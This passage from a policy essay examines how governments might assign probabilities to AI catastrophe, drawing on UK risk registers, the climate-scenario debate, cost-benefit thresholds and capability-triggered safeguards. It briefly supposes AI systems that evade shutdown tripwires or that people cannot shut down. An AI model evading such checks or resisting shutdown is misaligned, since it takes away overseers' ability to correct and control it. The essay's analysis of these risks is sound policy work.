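An official who receives no probabilities still has to decide which futures deserve money and attention, and so weights them anyway, as in the earlier worked example. The Department of Health and Social Care did this when it planned for three of the five 2026 scenarios and left out both slowdowns. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities can be useful for policy even when events are rare or unique. According to a summary of the paper, numerical forecasts also let people track who predicts AI progress accurately, and they complement scenarios rather than replace them.

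The UK does give likelihoods for other uncertain dangers. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Its companion document, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), explains that officials rate each risk's impact from 1 to 5 and place its likelihood in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. For most risks this is the chance that the event happens within five years, but for deliberate attacks the period is two years because such threats change more quickly.

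The government sometimes estimates the likelihood of events that have no close precedent. The register gives a pandemic caused by a still unknown pathogen a likelihood of 5–25%, and it also rates a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK or its allies.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because the world has had many pandemics, even if the next pathogen is unknown. The register also rates a defined "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill. "AI catastrophe" has no such definition, so before rating it, officials would have to describe a specific event, such as an AI system that disables a national payments network for a week while nobody can shut it down.

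The UK government avoids estimating a probability by classifying AI as a chronic risk, like climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 such long-term risks and calls traditional probabilistic methods "less effective" for them because they are systemic and enduring. The entry on AI discusses bias, fraud, cyberattacks, lost jobs and biological weapons, but it gives no likelihoods and doesn't mention loss of control. According to the BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*, the 2023 National Risk Register's description of AI focused on disinformation and reduced economic competitiveness.

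The chronic category suits gradual changes such as the effect of AI on jobs. It fits loss of control less well, because people could lose control slowly or in a sudden emergency. In February 2026, a parliamentary question titled *Artificial Intelligence* asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026) replied for the Cabinet Office that the register already treated AI as a chronic risk and that a separate AI risk register at the technology department included such scenarios. He did not say whether that register gives their likelihood. Narayan (2026), answering another question with the same title, wrote that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid AI progress.

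The register's bands are so wide that forecasters who disagree substantially might still choose the same band or neighbouring ones. If the tournament's risk of extinction were the same every year from 2022 to 2100, the AI experts' median of 3% would mean a risk of about 0.2% in any five years, which is on the boundary between the two lowest bands. Their 75th percentile of 12% would mean about 0.8%, and the superforecasters' median would mean about 0.02%. Most of the disagreement would therefore be about which of the two lowest bands to use. But many forecasters would not spread the risk evenly over time, and a catastrophe short of extinction would be more likely than extinction.

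A low estimate could also mislead people. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the risk at only 15%. Officials who published a number would therefore have to explain how that risk compares with familiar dangers.

### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate scientists had a similar argument two decades earlier. In 2000 the UN climate panel published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions and deliberately gave none of them a probability. Its 2001 assessment used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* that year that policymakers needed to know whether 5.8°C was a serious possibility or a remote one. He argued that if the experts who knew the scenarios best gave no probabilities, people who knew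 less would make their own guesses.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to write the scenarios, replied in the same journal that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, whereas future emissions depend on social and political choices that people have yet to make. They argued that a probability based on expert opinion would seem more precise than it was and encourage people to dismiss the real uncertainty.

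That same month, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper supplied the missing weights, as Schneider had predicted others would. Their calculation, published in *Science*, treated the scenarios as equally likely and gave a 90% chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9°C, assuming no policies to limit climate change. Equal weighting is a strong assumption, though it can look neutral, and its results depend on how many scenarios of each type the set happens to include.

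The same problem returned with RCP8.5, the highest-emissions pathway in the set that followed. It described a high-end future without climate policy, but many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", as if it were the most likely future. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading, partly because the pathway required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. The UN climate panel wrote in 2021 that such high emissions were considered unlikely. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed scenarios for the next round of climate modelling, went further and called emissions at that level implausible.

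Schneider was right about how people would use scenarios without probabilities, and a published judgement that RCP8.5 was unlikely might have prevented some of the confusion. But Grübler and Nakicenovic were also right that accurate probabilities were hard to give. In 2001, experts would have had to predict how cheap solar power would become and what governments would do about climate change. The warnings may have influenced those policies, so a later fall in a scenario's probability doesn't necessarily mean the earlier estimate was wrong.

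With AI, the lowest scenarios have become implausible first. By 2026, AI had outperformed the UK's AI Disappoints scenario and passed the OECD's ceiling for stalled progress in software. A reader who had given every scenario equal weight would have overestimated the chance of slow progress. The climate precedent is therefore a reason to revise any published probabilities regularly, but not to assume that the most extreme AI scenario will also prove exaggerated.

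### Deciding without an exact probability

The 2025 report calls the problem facing governments the "evidence dilemma". Bengio explained that measures taken early, on limited evidence, may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. But if governments wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to prevent the harm.

A government can often make a sensible decision without knowing the exact probability. It needs to know only whether the probability is high enough to justify a particular measure. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost £1 trillion and that a measure would halve its probability (all the figures in this example are invented). If the measure costs C, its benefits exceed its costs when

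p × 0.5 × £1 trillion > C

For a measure that costs £100 million, p has to be above 0.02%, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 10% should both support it. If the measure costs £100 billion, p has to be above 20%, so both should oppose it. They disagree only about measures with costs in between, such as £10 billion, for which the threshold is 2%. Publishing even a rough range would help officials identify which decisions depend on the dispute.

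Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that such policies should also help if the risk is high. The objection is fair because a measure may be worthwhile at every level of risk and still be far too weak if the danger is serious. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk. That claim is a judgement about probability, and it needs as much justification as a forecaster's estimate.

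#### Measures triggered by a capability

Governments and companies can also decide in advance what they will do if AI gains a particular ability. A developer names a dangerous capability, chooses a test for it and prepares a safeguard. It repeats the test as its models improve, and uses the safeguard once a model shows the capability. Holden Karnofsky called such plans "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. People who disagree about the probability can still agree on the plan, because a sceptic who expects AI never to gain the capability should also expect the safeguard to be little burden.

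Bengio distinguished plans in which new evidence of risk triggers a safeguard from plans in which developers must provide evidence of safety before they release a model. The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive, because only the first kind of plan then allows the release. Anthropic took an approach between the two when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections.

A trigger has to leave enough time to prepare. If time horizons keep growing about tenfold a year, as they have recently, a company that needs a year to improve its security would have to start when models' time horizons are about a tenth of the dangerous level.

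Annex A also mentions tripwires, which would detect misaligned behaviour in a system and shut it down. The UK government reported that experts disagreed about whether tripwires would work, because a sufficiently capable system might evade them. A trigger based on tests before release is harder to evade, but it may miss behaviour that appears only in use.

#### Policies that work in every scenario

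The Government Office for Science recommends using its scenarios to identify "robust actions". Officials ask how a proposed policy would perform in each scenario, then adapt it or prefer policies that do reasonably well in all of them. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, a review of the method behind the risk register, also calls scenario-building invaluable for understanding the broad impacts of risks.

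Annex A lists candidates, such as requiring companies to report large training runs and assess the safety of their models. It also warns that transparency and oversight would have much less effect if countries did not cooperate, because the rules would apply in only some of them. A reporting rule that works in Augmented Growth, where global cooperation scores 5, could therefore fail in Take-Off, where cooperation scores 1. A government that wanted protection in both scenarios would also need measures that do not depend on other countries.

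A government could prepare for the consequences of a disaster regardless of its cause. The UK government does this for other emergencies with national stockpiles and expert response teams. A backup communications network is useful whether a storm, a hostile state or an AI system disables the main one. The UK government also says that investing in addressing today's AI problems is likely to help with some future ones. Neither approach would be enough against a system that prevented people from regaining control.

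Testing policies in this way still involves implicit judgements about probability. If a policy has to work in every scenario, any single scenario can rule it out, however unlikely, while a future that nobody wrote down has no influence. The choice of scenarios therefore partly takes the place of explicit probabilities.

#### Criticism of waiting for evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticised demands for more evidence. Casper had helped to write the 2025 international report. The three pointed out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used similar demands to delay regulation. AI companies also control much of the relevant evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. The paper argued that governments should begin with rules that produce evidence, such as model registration, incident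 reporting and whistleblower protection.

Defenders of evidence-based policy can reply that badly designed rules also do harm, and that without evidence a government cannot tell which rules will work. Rishi Bommasani, who also helped write the 2025 report, and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that evidence should inform AI policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. The two positions are close on the first steps. They differ more on whether to impose burdensome restrictions while the evidence is still poor, and better reporting rules would not settle that.

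### When has rapid progress continued?

The phrase "if rapid AI progress continues" contains no measure, level or date, so nobody ever has to conclude that the condition has been met. This is a serious weakness in a basis for action, though one could defend the vagueness in a scientific summary because it leaves governments free to set their own thresholds.

The answer also depends on the measure of progress. Up to early 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss suggested slow progress, while METR's time horizons suggested very fast progress. Two officials could therefore have used good data and still drawn opposite conclusions from the same sentence.

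The EU's AI Act has a much clearer condition, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A company can easily check this, but abilities can grow without more training compute, so the threshold may stop indicating which models are risky.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same difficulty in forecasts of AI milestones. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters collectively gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. But the question defined matching human intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the 96% under that definition, but think the definition is too weak to matter much for policy.

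A better condition would combine several measures and specify who decides whether AI has met them. For example, a government could commit to stricter controls once independent evaluators find that a public model can complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work, and can break into a defended network. Models would meet the first part in about nine months at the recent rate of progress, or in about a year and a half at the slower long-run rate. To have the controls ready in time, the government would have to start work on them well before it knew which rate would hold.
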